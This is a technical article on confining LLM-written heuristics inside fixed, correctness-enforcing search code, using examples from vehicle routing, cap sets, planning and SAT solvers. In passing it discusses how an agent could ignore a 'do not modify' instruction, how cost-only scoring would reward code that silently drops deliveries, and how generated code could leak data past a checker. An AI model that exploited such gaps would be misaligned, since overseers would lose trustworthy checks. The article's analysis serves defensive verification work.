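# Keeping LLM-generated code inside a fixed, correctness-enforcing framework: how "AI agents on a leash" works and where it fails

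## What it means to keep generated code inside a fixed framework

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs, but some of those programs contain mistakes. One way to use such code anyway is to let the model write only part of a program. People write or check the rest, and the model cannot change it. This fixed code calls the model's part and determines how its output is used. Much of the research on this approach comes from optimization, the field concerned with finding efficient ways to route vehicles, pack containers or schedule machines. Some researchers in that field describe the approach as keeping AI agents on a leash.

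### A delivery company

A company might have 500 deliveries to make tomorrow and vans that each hold a limited load. Its planning program starts with a workable set of routes and searches for a shorter set. It removes a few stops, puts them back one at a time wherever they add the least distance, keeps the result if it is an improvement, and repeats this many thousands of times. The difficult part is choosing which stops to remove, and the company lets an LLM write the rule for that.

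The fixed code does everything else. It adds a stop to a van's route only if the van has room, and it does not finish a round until every stop is back on a route. If the model writes a bad rule, the routes may be longer than necessary, but they still include every customer and do not overload any van.

The rule in this example is *generated code*, meaning that an LLM wrote it and everyone treats it as possibly faulty. The loop around it is the *outer framework*. The *interface* between them consists of the inputs the rule receives (the current routes and the distances), the output it may return (a list of stop numbers) and the data it can change. A narrow interface provides much of the protection, because a list of stop numbers cannot express an overloaded van. The list can still repeat a stop or include one that does not exist, so the framework has to handle those errors.

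The rule is also a *heuristic*: it guides a search toward good answers without guaranteeing them. An answer is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint, and *optimal* if it is feasible and no other feasible answer is better. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Five cities lie on the edge of a square with sides of length 2, and the task is to find the shortest round trip through all of them. The search starts from a feasible trip of length 9.236. The model then proposes a trip that visits one city twice and leaves another out. A validation step rejects this trip and sends it back to the model with the reason. The second attempt visits every city once and has length 8, which is optimal because the trip follows the edge of the square.

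The faulty trip has a length of about 8.06, so a program that compared only lengths would have accepted it as an improvement. It therefore helps to distinguish checkers from evaluators. A *checker* accepts or rejects an output or a proof against a stated property. An *evaluator* scores generated code during development, for example by counting how many bins a packing rule uses over a fixed set of problems. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark for heuristics written by LLMs, does both. It requires the model's program to fit a standard function signature, then verifies that the results are correct and scores their quality.

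A checker can test only what is in the *specification*, the precise statement of what the code or its output must satisfy. If the delivery company's specification omits drivers' working hours, a fourteen-hour route will pass. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the company, that includes the framework, the compiler that turns it into machine instructions, the table of distances and the list of customers. The generated code should stay outside the trusted base so that the company can replace it as often as it likes.

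### Where the leash comes from

In the spring of 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, described how he codes with LLMs in a post that *Coding with LLMs* (2025) reproduces. He recommended keeping a "very tight leash" on the model, which he called an "over-eager junior intern savant". He would describe one small change, ask the model for several approaches before any code, and have it draft one of them. Then he would look up the functions he did not know, test the draft, save it and repeat the process.

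That June, in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students and aspiring founders, Karpathy made the same point about coding agents, which are LLMs that edit and run code by themselves. A 1,000-line change that arrived instantly was no use to him, because he still had to check it for bugs and security problems. He recommended small steps and quick checks by a person. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, reported that Karpathy's slides advised keeping the AI on a tight leash and making human verification easy and fast.

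The talk's teaching example comes closer to a fixed framework. Karpathy doubted that a student could just ask a chatbot to teach physics. He preferred one application that helps a teacher create a course, which people can inspect, and another that serves the course to students and keeps the model to the syllabus.

*VRPAgent* (Berto, Hottung and colleagues, October 2025) describes a system that follows the principle of "keeping AI agents on a leash". The paper cites no source for the phrase, so it is unclear whether it came from Karpathy. The system plans vehicle routes much as the delivery company does. An LLM writes the rules for which customers to remove and in what order to put them back, and a fixed search does the rest. The leash here is a program, which the paper calls "correctness-enforcing". The researchers instruct the LLM to write rules that stay varied over millions of rounds of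 search, too many for anyone to review the results individually.

Human review and automated checks have different weaknesses. A human reviewer can notice almost anything, including a security hole or a misunderstanding of the task that no specification mentions, but reviewers read slowly and get tired. A program applies the same test to the millionth output as to the first, but it misses any problem it wasn't written to check. Three of the VRPAgent researchers read the best generated rules to judge their readability and novelty, but the validity of the routes did not depend on that reading.

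Human oversight also loosens as people come to trust the models, while a checker's result does not depend on that trust. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a later interview, excerpted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he could not remember when he had last corrected one and said, "I just trusted the system more and more."

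By then Karpathy had built something closer to the second kind of leash himself. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) set an agent to improve the training of a small language model overnight. The agent edits one file and is supposed to leave a second file alone, which holds the data preparation and the evaluation. Each experiment trains for five minutes, so about a hundred can run in a night. The design also reflects the older concern, since one reason he gives for the single file is that it keeps changes reviewable.

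### Fixed and formally verified

In *autoresearch*, the evaluation file is fixed only by a "do not modify" instruction in the documentation, which an agent could disobey. A stronger arrangement gives the generated code no means of changing the framework. Under either arrangement, the framework may still contain bugs, and keeping it fixed keeps those bugs in place.

Formal verification addresses that separate problem by stating a property of the program as a theorem and having a machine check the proof. VRPAgent's claim to guarantee correctness rests instead on an argument about how its search is designed. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) applies formal verification to a planner, a program that finds sequences of actions leading to a goal. It implements the search in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, and proves that every plan the search returns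 is valid. The LLM must supply a proof that its heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost, is never too high. Given that proof, the plan is also optimal.

Their small trusted base includes Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime, the code that reads the problem files, and the definitions of what the planning language means. Pereira and colleagues also warn that the guarantee applies to the model of the task, so a plan can satisfy every theorem and still be unsafe in practice if the model is a poor description of the real system.

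Few systems go this far. Pereira and colleagues compared LeanPlan with other work in which LLMs search for high-scoring programs. They found that some of those systems verify individual outputs, but none proves that a program has a given property on problems outside the set used to score it. The word "guarantees" in this literature may therefore refer to a proof or only to a sensible design.

Four other terms come up constantly alongside the fixed framework, and a system may combine several of them with it.

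*Testing* means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. It can reveal a fault, but it doesn't show how the program behaves on untested inputs.

*Sandboxing* runs a program in an isolated environment that limits its access to files, network connections, memory and processor time. This contains the damage the program can do, but it doesn't check whether a delivery route the program produces is any good.

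*Formal verification* proves that a program satisfies its specification on every input that meets the stated assumptions, including inputs far larger than any used in testing. The proof is only as reliable as the specification and the trusted base.

*Guarded code generation* restricts what the model may write, or filters out code that breaks the rules. *Vulcan* (2025), for instance, has models write in a small language without pointers, recursion or unbounded loops, so certain faults cannot be expressed.

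### Four different guarantees

"Correct" can mean at least four things for a program of this kind, and a system may deliver one of them without the others.

The first aim is valid answers, meaning that every customer is on a route and no van is overloaded. The fixed framework serves this aim best, and the quality of the generated code hardly affects it. The sample code that Berto and colleagues give their model as a starting point picks between 10 and 20 customers at random and shuffles them. This heuristic is close to worthless, but the search around it can still return valid routes.

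A correct answer is not necessarily a good one. "Good" sometimes means optimal, as in LeanPlan, but more often it means lower-cost than the existing method's answer within the time available. Pereira and colleagues point out that a heuristic that always returns zero meets their correctness requirement, because it never overestimates, but gives the search no help.

The program also has to stop. The random sample code in VRPAgent contains a loop that keeps drawing customers until it has collected enough different ones. This takes an instant with 500 customers, but with fewer than ten the loop would never end because there are too few to collect. A framework that checked the clock only between rounds would then wait forever. Even a program that eventually stops may take too long. LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test problems within limits of 300 seconds of processor time and 8 GiB of memory each.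 It produced no plan for the rest, so its proof of optimality was of no practical use on them.

The last guarantee is that the generated code has no side effects and does nothing beyond returning its output. It should not delete files, contact a server or alter data that the framework relies on. A removal rule could return a perfect list of stops while also copying the customer database to someone else's machine, and a checker that inspects only the routes would accept the result. Chacón Sartori and colleagues caution that screening a program's syntax and imported libraries does not replace a sandbox, since permitted libraries can themselves open files and connections.

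### What each kind of evidence can establish

An argument from design can mainly show that the output is valid. In the delivery example, every stop is on a route at the start and no van is overloaded. Each round puts back exactly the stops it took out, and only where there is room, so the same is true at the end. A property that holds at the start and that every step preserves is called an *invariant*. The argument holds for any list the model's rule might return, provided the framework handles malformed lists and the programmers built the loop they describe. It does not establish how long the routes will be.

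A machine-checked proof removes most of that assumption about the programmers. It can establish validity, optimality or termination for every input within its stated assumptions. It seldom shows whether the program is fast enough to be worth running, which LeanPlan determined by experiment.

Experiments are the main evidence that the answers are good. On problems with 1,000 and 2,000 customers, Berto and colleagues measured results 0.1 to 0.3 percent better than those of a leading hand-written method, which no one could have learned by inspecting the framework. A single bad run can also refute a claim of validity or termination, but no number of good runs can prove one. Experimental results apply only to the models and problems tested.

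Code audits, in which people read the generated programs, are good at finding causes. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) compared programs that LLMs wrote with and without encouragement to speed up the search. Some of the encouraged versions became slower or less correct, and an audit traced those regressions to six kinds of mistake. The risk was highest where the model had replaced the solver's own machinery with unverified shortcuts. An audit can also uncover side effects that don't appear in the output. However, it covers only the programs somebody read, and finding no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

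Observing systems in use can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, and it shows whether the design works outside a laboratory. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of *autoresearch* on Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old template software. About 120 automated experiments, checked against 974 existing tests, made it 53 percent faster on its benchmarks. Willison thinks the work would have been impossible without those tests. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same experiments without them, and one success cannot show how often such projects go wrong.

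## The argument from design: a routing solver that keeps its answers valid

The 974 tests in Lütke's project covered only the cases someone had thought to test, but an argument from design must hold for anything the generated code sends through the interface. This is easiest to see when the model writes a single small function, as in a well-known program from pure mathematics.

### A program that builds cap sets

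In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a function and an evaluator keeps the versions that score well. One of the problems it was applied to is finding as large a *cap set* as possible. A cap set is a set of vectors, each a list of *n* digits that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position.

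People wrote almost all of the program, and the LLM writes only the `priority` function, which takes a vector and returns its score. The program scores every vector, sorts the vectors by score and works down the list. Starting from an empty set, it adds a vector only if the result is still a cap set.

The empty set is a cap set, and the loop never adds a vector that would break the property, so the finished set must be a cap set too. The scores affect only the order in which the loop tries the vectors.

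If the priority function is useless and gives every vector the same score, the loop takes the vectors in counting order. It accepts only the vectors made of 0s and 1s, because a vector containing a 2 always completes a forbidden triple with two earlier vectors, the one with its 2s changed to 0s and the one with its 2s changed to 1s. In eight dimensions, even this useless function gives a valid set of 256 vectors, half the size of the 512-vector set from the best function that FunSearch found. The record before FunSearch was 496.

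The function can still crash, run forever or return something that isn't a number, and then there is no set. FunSearch discards programs that fail in these ways. It also checks the finished set a second time before counting its members, which is useful only if the loop has a mistake.

### VRPAgent's search, step by step

Berto and colleagues built VRPAgent around *large neighborhood search*, the delivery company's method of removing stops and putting them back. For the basic problem, in which vans have limited capacity, the search works as follows.

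1. Fixed code creates the starting solution, which gives every customer a separate route. This is an expensive plan, but a valid one.
2. The generated removal rule, a C++ function named `select_by_llm_1`, looks at the current routes and returns a list of customer numbers. Fixed code takes those customers off their routes.
3. The generated ordering rule, `sort_by_llm_1`, puts the removed customers in some order.
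4. Fixed code reinserts the customers one at a time in that order. Each goes wherever it adds the least to the total cost.
5. Fixed code decides whether to keep the new routes. It keeps them if they are cheaper. It may also keep worse ones under *simulated annealing*, a rule that sometimes accepts a step backwards so that the search does not get stuck.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the time is up, and the program returns the current routes.

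The C++ code is stricter than the pseudocode in the paper. In the pseudocode, the removal operator returns the partly emptied routes, so it could in principle return anything. In the C++ code, it returns only a list of numbers, and the model never edits a route.

In step 6, if simulated annealing has just accepted a worse set of routes, the pseudocode returns that set instead of the best one found. The general outline of such a search in the tutorial by Chacón Sartori and colleagues stores the best solution in a separate variable to avoid this. The difference affects the quality of the routes but not their validity.

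### The invariant and its proof

Berto and colleagues do not write out a proof that the search keeps its routes feasible, but it is short enough to give here. Call the customers who are currently off their routes the *pool*. The invariant has two parts:

- every customer is in exactly one place, either on one route or in the pool;
- the total demand on each route is no more than the capacity of a van.

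Both parts hold at the start. Every customer has a route, the pool is empty, and each van carries one customer's order, which fits as long as no order exceeds a van's capacity.

Removal preserves them whichever customers the rule chose. The customers on the list move from their routes to the pool, and removing a stop can only lower a route's load.

Ordering changes the sequence of the pool and nothing else, provided that the function really does return the same customers.

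Reinsertion takes one customer from the pool and considers only positions on routes with enough room for the order. If no route has room, it opens a new one, where the order fits for the same reason as at the start. Either way, the customer moves from the pool to exactly one route, and no van is overloaded. After the last insertion the pool is empty, so every customer is on a route and the solution is feasible.

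The acceptance step keeps either the old routes or the new ones. Both are feasible, so even a bad choice leaves the solver with feasible routes. By induction, the routes are feasible at the end of every round.

The proof assumes that the fixed code puts each customer in the best position that has room, although the pseudocode specifies only a "locally optimal position". It also assumes that the solver can open a new route at any time. Berto and colleagues' problem description allows this because it doesn't limit the number of vehicles, but that is less realistic for a company with a fixed number of vans.

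### Four customers, two orders

In this example, each van can carry 10 units, and four customers, A, B, C and D, have demands of 6, 5, 4 and 3. The depot is at a street corner in a square grid, and distances are in blocks. A is 4 blocks east of the depot and B is 4 blocks north. C is 4 east and 1 north, and D is 3 east and 2 north.

The current plan has one van visiting A and D and another visiting B and C. The routes are 12 and 16 blocks long, 28 in total. The removal rule takes out the last two customers, C and D. That leaves one van with A (load 6) and one with B (load 5), and each drives 8 blocks.

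C and D would each be cheapest to serve on A's route, but A's van has room for only one, so the ordering rule determines which one gets the place.

| Order | Customer reinserted first | Customer reinserted second | Loads | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | C joins A (+2) | D no longer fits with A and joins B (+6) | 10 and 8 | 24 |
| D, C | D joins A (+4) | C no longer fits with A and joins B (+8) | 9 and 9 | 28 |

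The order C, D gives the optimal plan, while D, C returns the plan the search already had. Neither order can overload a van, because the fixed code adds up the load before every insertion.

The same town shows why the unlimited fleet matters. Suppose the removal rule picks all four customers and the ordering rule returns D, C, B, A. D gets a van, and C joins it because that adds little distance, for a load of 7. B does not fit there, so it gets a second van. A has a demand of 6 and fits in neither van, since the loads would be 13 and 11, so the search opens a third route. If the company owned only two vans, the fixed code would have nowhere to put A, even though a valid plan with two vans exists. The order chosen by the generated code would then determine whether a round ended in a feasible solution. The simplest fix is to discard such a round and keep the old routes, but the search would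 also have to start from a plan that uses two vans, and one route per customer would take four.

### Time windows and optional customers

VRPAgent also handles a version of the problem in which each customer accepts deliveries only during a set time window. A van that arrives early waits. The invariant needs a third part, which requires every van to begin service at each stop before that customer's window closes.

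With capacity, removing a stop is obviously harmless. With time windows it takes an argument. If a van visits customer *i* and then *j*, the time at which it starts serving *j* is

start(*j*) = max(opening time of *j*, start(*i*) + service time at *i* + travel time from *i* to *j*).

Suppose *k* used to come between *i* and *j*. Without *k*, the van drives straight from *i* to *j*. If travel times obey the *triangle inequality*, which means that a direct trip never takes longer than a detour, the van reaches *j* and starts serving it no later than before. The same is true of every later stop. These stops were all on time with *k* on the route, so removing *k* can't make any of them late.

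A table of the fastest possible travel times always satisfies the inequality, because the fastest way from *i* to *j* can't be slower than going through *k*. Tables in real software sometimes violate it. If a program rounds travel times to the nearest minute, two legs of 1.4 minutes become 1 minute each, while a direct trip of 2.7 minutes becomes 3. Removing *k* can then make a later customer late by a minute, though the time saved by not serving *k* often offsets the delay. Rounding all travel times up prevents the problem, as does having the fixed code recheck a route's timetable after each removal.

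Reinsertion takes more work than before because a new stop delays every later one, so the fixed code has to check the new customer's time window and every later window on the route. A separate route must also remain available as a last resort, so a van starting from the depot must be able to reach each customer in time.

VRPAgent's third problem doesn't require visiting every customer. Each customer carries a prize, and the aim is to collect large prizes on short routes. The invariant therefore has to allow unvisited customers. The fixed code must also handle a removal list that includes some of them, because the best rule the LLM wrote for this problem sometimes begins its selection with an unvisited customer.

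### What the interface lets through

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the generated functions behave as described. Berto and colleagues print the C++ header files and example code they give the model, and these show that the functions can do much more than their descriptions cover. The paper describes no check on the output of either function.

The ordering function is the weakest point. It receives the list of removed customers and edits it in place, so it can add and delete entries. If it deletes D in the example above, the fixed code reinserts C beside A and stops. No van is overloaded, but D gets no delivery, and the total cost is 18, below the optimum of 24. An acceptance rule based only on cost will count this as an improvement, and no valid solution can cost less.

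The same is true one level up, when VRPAgent scores candidate rules during development. It scores each pair of rules by the average cost of the routes they produce, plus a small penalty for each line of code, and lower scores win. A rule that leaves customers out of the routes would get an excellent score. The LLM-driven evolution would then keep the fault and build on it, whereas it discards most ordinary bugs because they make a program's score worse.

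A rule that lost a customer in every round would be easy to notice, because it would soon leave almost nobody on the routes and the costs would be absurdly low. A very rare fault could go unnoticed. On a problem with 1,000 customers, losing one might lower the total cost by something like 0.1 percent, a sizable part of VRPAgent's published lead over the best hand-written method. The argument from design does not by itself rule out such a fault, but nothing in the results suggests that one occurred. In the benchmark table, Berto and colleagues note that a competing solver, NVIDIA's cuOpt, failed to find feasible solutions to some of the largest problems with time windows, so they were tracking feasibility at least there.

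An ordinary coding mistake can make a customer go missing. The instructions call for random behavior, and a natural way to write a random ordering in C++ is to pass the standard sorting function a comparison that draws a new random number each time. C++ requires comparisons to be consistent with each other. If they aren't, the behavior is undefined, and the sort may even read beyond the end of the list. The researchers give the model a helper function, `argsort`, which makes this easy to avoid by computing all the scores first, but nothing forces the model to use it.

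A fixed *permutation test* covers this gap. The framework keeps its own copy of the removed customers and, after the ordering function returns, checks that the new list contains each of them exactly once. If it doesn't, the framework uses its copy in the original order. Since a round removes only a few customers, the test takes a few dozen operations, far fewer than reinserting them.

The test would be unnecessary if the model's function returned a score for each removed customer, as FunSearch's functions do for vectors, and the framework did the sorting. A function that takes the whole list as input could still produce any order, and no set of scores could drop a customer. The removal rule is harder to handle this way. The researchers want each chosen customer to be close to at least one other chosen customer, which is more natural to write as a function that builds a group step by step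 than as a ranking of all 1,000 customers.

The removal function returns a list of integers that identify customers, and the same numbering uses 0 for the depot. The example code draws numbers from 1 upwards and collects them in a structure that excludes repeats, but the model can replace all of this code. If a rule returned 0, the fixed code might look up the depot's route, get a meaningless answer, and later insert the depot into a route as a customer with no demand. A number larger than the number of customers could make the code read past the end of its tables. A repeated number could put the same customer into the pool twice, and comparing the lists before and after sorting would not reveal this, because both would contain the duplicate. A *range and uniqueness test* catches these errors by requiring every entry to lie between 1 and the number of customers and to occur only once. In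 the basic version and the version with time windows, each entry must also be on a route.

An endless loop, which is possible in the example code, never returns control to the framework, so another process has to enforce a time limit by stopping the program. The company still gets valid routes if the framework saved the last accepted set where that process can read it. Otherwise, all the earlier work is lost.

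Memory errors are the most serious problem for the argument. C++ does not normally check whether an index lies inside a list, and the generated functions run in the same memory as the routes, the demands and the capacity. VRPAgent stores each route's total demand next to the route to avoid adding up the stops every time. Suppose a stray write sets this stored total to zero for the route with A and C, whose real load is 10. The fixed code would then calculate that there is plenty of room for D, and the van would carry 13. The result would be invalid even though the framework worked as designed, because the proof holds only if nothing but the framework changes those numbers.

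The header files offer some protection by passing the solution to the removal function as `const`, so the compiler rejects ordinary attempts to change it. This prevents accidental changes, such as assigning a new value to a route's demand, but it doesn't prevent code from indexing past the end of some other list or casting `const` away, which C++ allows.

A *separate process* for the generated code closes the gap, since the operating system keeps the memory of two processes apart. The difficulty is speed. Berto and colleagues plan for millions of rounds, and if two million of them are to fit into a minute, each has 30 microseconds. Sending the routes to another process and waiting for a list to come back could take as long as the round itself. A cheaper arrangement is to run the entire search in one process, generated code included, and have a second program check the final routes against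 its own copy of the demands and capacity. This takes one check per run instead of millions. It can't rescue a search that has gone wrong, but it stops the company from sending out an overloaded van. (Writing the rules in a memory-safe language would remove most of the danger at its source.)

According to the October 2025 paper, VRPAgent's public repository contains the best heuristics, and the researchers promised to release the rest of the code on acceptance. The permutation and range tests would belong in the search code, not in the heuristics, so the paper and the heuristics do not show whether the search performs them.

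The heuristics contain checks of their own. One of the three experts who read the best rule for the basic problem found "many sanity checks that might be unnecessary". It would be a mistake to rely on these checks, because the penalty on code length rewards the model for deleting lines that have no effect on the training problems, and one of the standard instructions is to pick a component that may be unimportant and remove every trace of it. A check that has never caught anything is an obvious candidate for removal. Checks in the fixed code don't face this risk, and the framework can apply them on every call. This matters because the rules behave randomly. For example, the best ordering rule for time windows chooses among ten strategies each time it runs.

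### When the model also writes the repair step

All the gaps above have small, easy fixes because VRPAgent doesn't let the model control reinsertion. Some researchers have since dropped that restriction. In *G-LNS*, Zhao, Wang and Zeng (2026) have an LLM write pairs of functions, one that takes a solution apart and one that puts it back together. They argue that the two belong together because a good repair depends on how the solution was taken apart. They keep a table of how well each pair performs and ask the model to redesign successful pairs as a unit.

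The published repair function for capacitated routing does its own capacity checks. It skips any route where the new customer would not fit, and at the end it merges short routes only if their combined load is within capacity. Both checks look sound, but they are now part of the generated code, and the next mutation may rewrite them. Someone therefore has to verify again, for every new version of the function, that the routes are feasible.

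G-LNS also changes the removal step. Its generated removal function returns both the list of removed customers and the partial solution, so it can lose a customer by leaving them out of both, and even a correct repair function would not detect the loss. One of the published removal functions, for the traveling salesman problem (finding a single round trip through a set of cities), has a related bug. When it has to remove every city, it returns their positions in the list instead of their names. The bug did no harm because these are the same set of numbers when the cities are numbered from zero, and the experiments never remove more than a fifth of the cities. With another numbering, the function could omit a real city and return one that doesn't exist.

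Before adding a new function to the collection, Zhao and colleagues check that it runs without errors and within a time limit on a set of small problems. After that, as they describe it, the search evaluates each new solution by cost alone. A function with a fault that appears only on large problems, or in one random branch out of many, can pass the check and then produce the lowest-cost solution of the run.

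In *Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and let the model rewrite all seven components of the search: the starting solution, removal, repair, the choice between competing operators, the weights behind that choice, the acceptance rule and the number of customers to remove. In their specification, they instruct the model to make the starting solution "valid" and the repaired one "feasible", but the formula that scores its code has no term for feasibility. The formula rewards low cost and subtracts points for slow code and for operators that the search hardly uses.

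The formula compares each solution with the best-known cost, which is 24 for the town with four customers. A repair function that leaves out D reaches 18. Yu and colleagues' runs stop as soon as a solution reaches the best-known cost, and they record its distance from the optimum as zero. Unless a check that the paper does not describe caught the error, the solution with the missing delivery would be recorded as a perfect score. This does not show that their results contain such errors. They have published the evolved code, so anyone can run it and check whether its solutions include every customer.

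They had good reason to include repair, because that was where the model's code helped most in their experiments on capacitated routing. Hand-written components alone left an average gap of 4.6 percent to the best-known solutions after 1,000 rounds. Replacing only the repair functions with evolved ones reduced the gap to about 1.4 or 1.5 percent, while replacing only the removal functions reduced it by just 1 to 8 percent of its original size. A design that keeps repair fixed to keep answers valid may therefore give up the largest gains.

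VRPAgent may keep some of the benefit of evolved repair functions. Yu and colleagues report that these functions often place customers with high demand or far from the depot first, so that difficult customers aren't left until the routes have no room. That is an ordering rule, which VRPAgent's model can write without changing the insertion code. Several of the criteria in its best ordering rule are demand and distance to the depot. Neither group has measured how much of the benefit remains when the model controls only the order.

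The model can also write the repair step without losing the guarantee if the framework validates each proposal before the acceptance step, as in the work of Chacón Sartori and colleagues. Here, fixed code would add up the loads on the rebuilt routes and check that every customer appears exactly once. If the routes failed any check, it would discard the proposal and keep the previous routes. The proof is then even shorter: the current solution is always feasible because only a solution that passes the checks can replace it.

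The starting solution needs the same check, with one route per customer as the fallback. After that, four of Yu and colleagues' seven components cannot make a solution invalid, because the choice of operator, the weights, the acceptance rule and the number of customers to remove only guide the search. Checking solutions afterwards wastes work when the repair function is bad. The search can run for an hour, reject everything that function produces, and finish with the routes it started from. VRPAgent avoids this because its insertion step turns any complete list of customers into feasible routes, so every round produces a candidate the search can consider.

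## Machine-checked proofs about generated code and its answers

An invariant in the fixed code keeps VRPAgent's routes feasible, and a person can check that argument on paper. A machine can check such arguments too, along with arguments about the generated code itself. The latter matter when the answer has to be optimal as well as valid, because the fixed code alone may not guarantee optimality.

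### Valid plans from any heuristic

Each task for a planner consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Researchers group tasks that share the same kinds of objects and actions into *domains*. In the Miconic domain, a lift carries passengers between floors. It can move to any other floor, pick up a waiting passenger or let a passenger out. Each task has its own floors and passengers.

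*Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of the states it has reached, along with each one's previous state and the action that led to it. It takes the state with the lowest heuristic estimate, tries every action possible there and adds any new states to the list. When it reaches a state that satisfies the goal, it follows the records back to the start and returns the actions in order.

The invariant is that the actions recorded for each state lead to it from the starting state. It holds for the starting state, which needs no actions, and it continues to hold because each new entry extends a correct record by one possible action. The search itself checks whether a state meets the goal, so every plan it returns is valid, whatever numbers the heuristic produces.

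*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) relied on this property to use Python heuristics written by LLMs. For each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a model wrote 25 candidates, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training tasks. Depending on the model, 8.5 to 64.5 percent of the candidates crashed on every training task, which wasted a little money but could not produce a bad plan. The heuristics from the best model, DeepSeek R1, solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 for a leading general-purpose heuristic in the same planner.

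The argument holds only if the heuristic finishes and does not change the search's data. Python enforces neither condition. If a heuristic overwrote the stored goal, for example, the search could stop in the wrong state and return a useless plan. A separate validator, which replays the finished plan from the start, would catch this. Planning researchers have had such a program, VAL, since 2003.

The search can also miss a valid plan. Planners commonly discard a state whose heuristic estimate is infinite, since infinity means that the goal can't be reached from there. If the heuristic wrongly gives a solvable state an infinite estimate, the search may discard the only route to the goal. Corrêa and colleagues' prompt therefore includes a reminder that solvable states need finite values.

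*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Rust, whose compiler normally stops a function from changing data it may only read. This meets one of the two conditions. However, the task description in this system is also a Rust program, and a mistake in it would make the search return valid plans for the wrong task.

### Checking the answers instead

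When the generated code has deep access to the program around it, it is hard to argue from the design alone that the answers will be correct. An alternative is to trust neither the generated code nor the surrounding program, and to check every answer.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did this for the *Boolean satisfiability problem*, or SAT. A SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or not y", and a SAT solver determines whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause. Chip designers use SAT solvers to test whether two circuits do the same thing.

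If a solver finds such a choice, anyone can substitute the values into the formula and look. It is harder to check a claim that the formula is unsatisfiable, because the claim covers every possible choice, and a formula with 1,000 variables has 2^1000 of them. The solver therefore has to supply a proof. Take these four clauses:

- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

Suppose x is false. The first clause then forces y to be true and the second forces it to be false, a contradiction. So x must be true, and the proof adds the one-word clause "x". The third clause now forces y to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, so the proof adds the *empty clause*, which nothing can satisfy, and is complete.

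Solvers write such proofs in a format called DRAT, as a list of clauses that a checker can test one at a time. (DRAT also allows a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, provided that adding it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.) The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the proof or who wrote its heuristics.

That is useful here because the interface gives generated code broad access to the solver. Sun and colleagues let an LLM rewrite up to seven of the solver's functions, including those that decide when to restart the search and which learned clauses to delete. These functions are supposed to only guide the search, but they can also use the solver's internal variables, which the researchers deliberately exposed to get more varied code. One generated restart function also triggers a cleanup of the clause database and rebuilds the queue of variables. If a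 function like this damaged the wrong data, the solver could report that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable.

After the search for better heuristics, the researchers ran the new solvers on all the benchmark problems. A separate program substituted each reported assignment into the original formula, and an existing checker, drat-trim, tested each proof of unsatisfiability. The researchers would have discarded any solver that failed a check, but every reported answer passed. The new solvers were also often much faster. On a set of 20 problems about assigning a processor's registers, the evolved solver solved 18 within the time limit, while the original solved about six.

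These checks covered finished solvers on benchmark problems, so they do not show that the same solvers will be right about new formulas. A company that wanted that guarantee would have to keep running the checkers in production, and the overhead can be considerable because proofs of unsatisfiability can be enormous. Every answer would then have a certificate, but a bad heuristic could still leave the solver without an answer.

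Pereira and colleagues cite a 2025 planner by Simon Dold and colleagues that extends the idea to optimal plans. During each search, the planner writes a proof of optimality for an independent checker to validate. LeanPlan replaces these separate proofs with one proof per domain, which must be about the heuristic.

### Why optimal plans need a proof about the heuristic

LeanPlan uses *A\* search*, which scores each state by the cost of the cheapest known path to it plus the estimated cost from there to the goal. It repeatedly picks the state with the lowest score and stops when that state is a goal.

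An estimate that is too high can mislead A*. Suppose a task has a two-step plan and a three-step plan. After one step of the shorter plan, only one step remains, but the heuristic estimates 5, so the state has a rank of 6. If the estimates along the longer plan are accurate, its states all have a rank of 3. A* follows that plan to the goal and never returns to the shorter one. The three-step plan is valid, so replaying it in a validator would not reveal that a shorter one exists.

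A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, A* cannot make this mistake. Until A* finishes, its list contains at least one state on an optimal plan that it has reached at the lowest possible cost. That state's rank is at most the cost of the optimal plan, so A* takes it before any goal reached at a higher cost.

Admissibility is awkward to prove directly, because the remaining cost depends on every possible plan. LeanPlan instead requires proofs of two simpler properties. If *h*(*s*) is the estimate for state *s* and *c*(*a*) is the cost of action *a*, they are:

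- *goal awareness*: *h*(*s*) = 0 for every goal state *s*;
- *consistency*: *h*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*a*) + *h*(*t*) whenever action *a* leads from state *s* to state *t*.

Consistency means that an action can lower the estimate by no more than the action costs. Take any plan with actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ that leads from *s*₀ through *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on to a goal state *s*ₙ. Applying the inequality at every step gives

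*h*(*s*₀) ≤ *c*(*a*₁) + *h*(*s*₁) ≤ *c*(*a*₁) + *c*(*a*₂) + *h*(*s*₂) ≤ … ≤ *c*(*a*₁) + … + *c*(*a*ₙ) + *h*(*s*ₙ).

The last term is zero by goal awareness, so the estimate at the start is at most the cost of the plan. This holds for every plan, including the lowest-cost one. The two properties need to hold only in states reachable from the start, because these plans pass only through such states.

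### The lift heuristic

For Miconic, the LLM wrote the heuristic

*h* = 2|*W*| + |*R*| + |*F*|.

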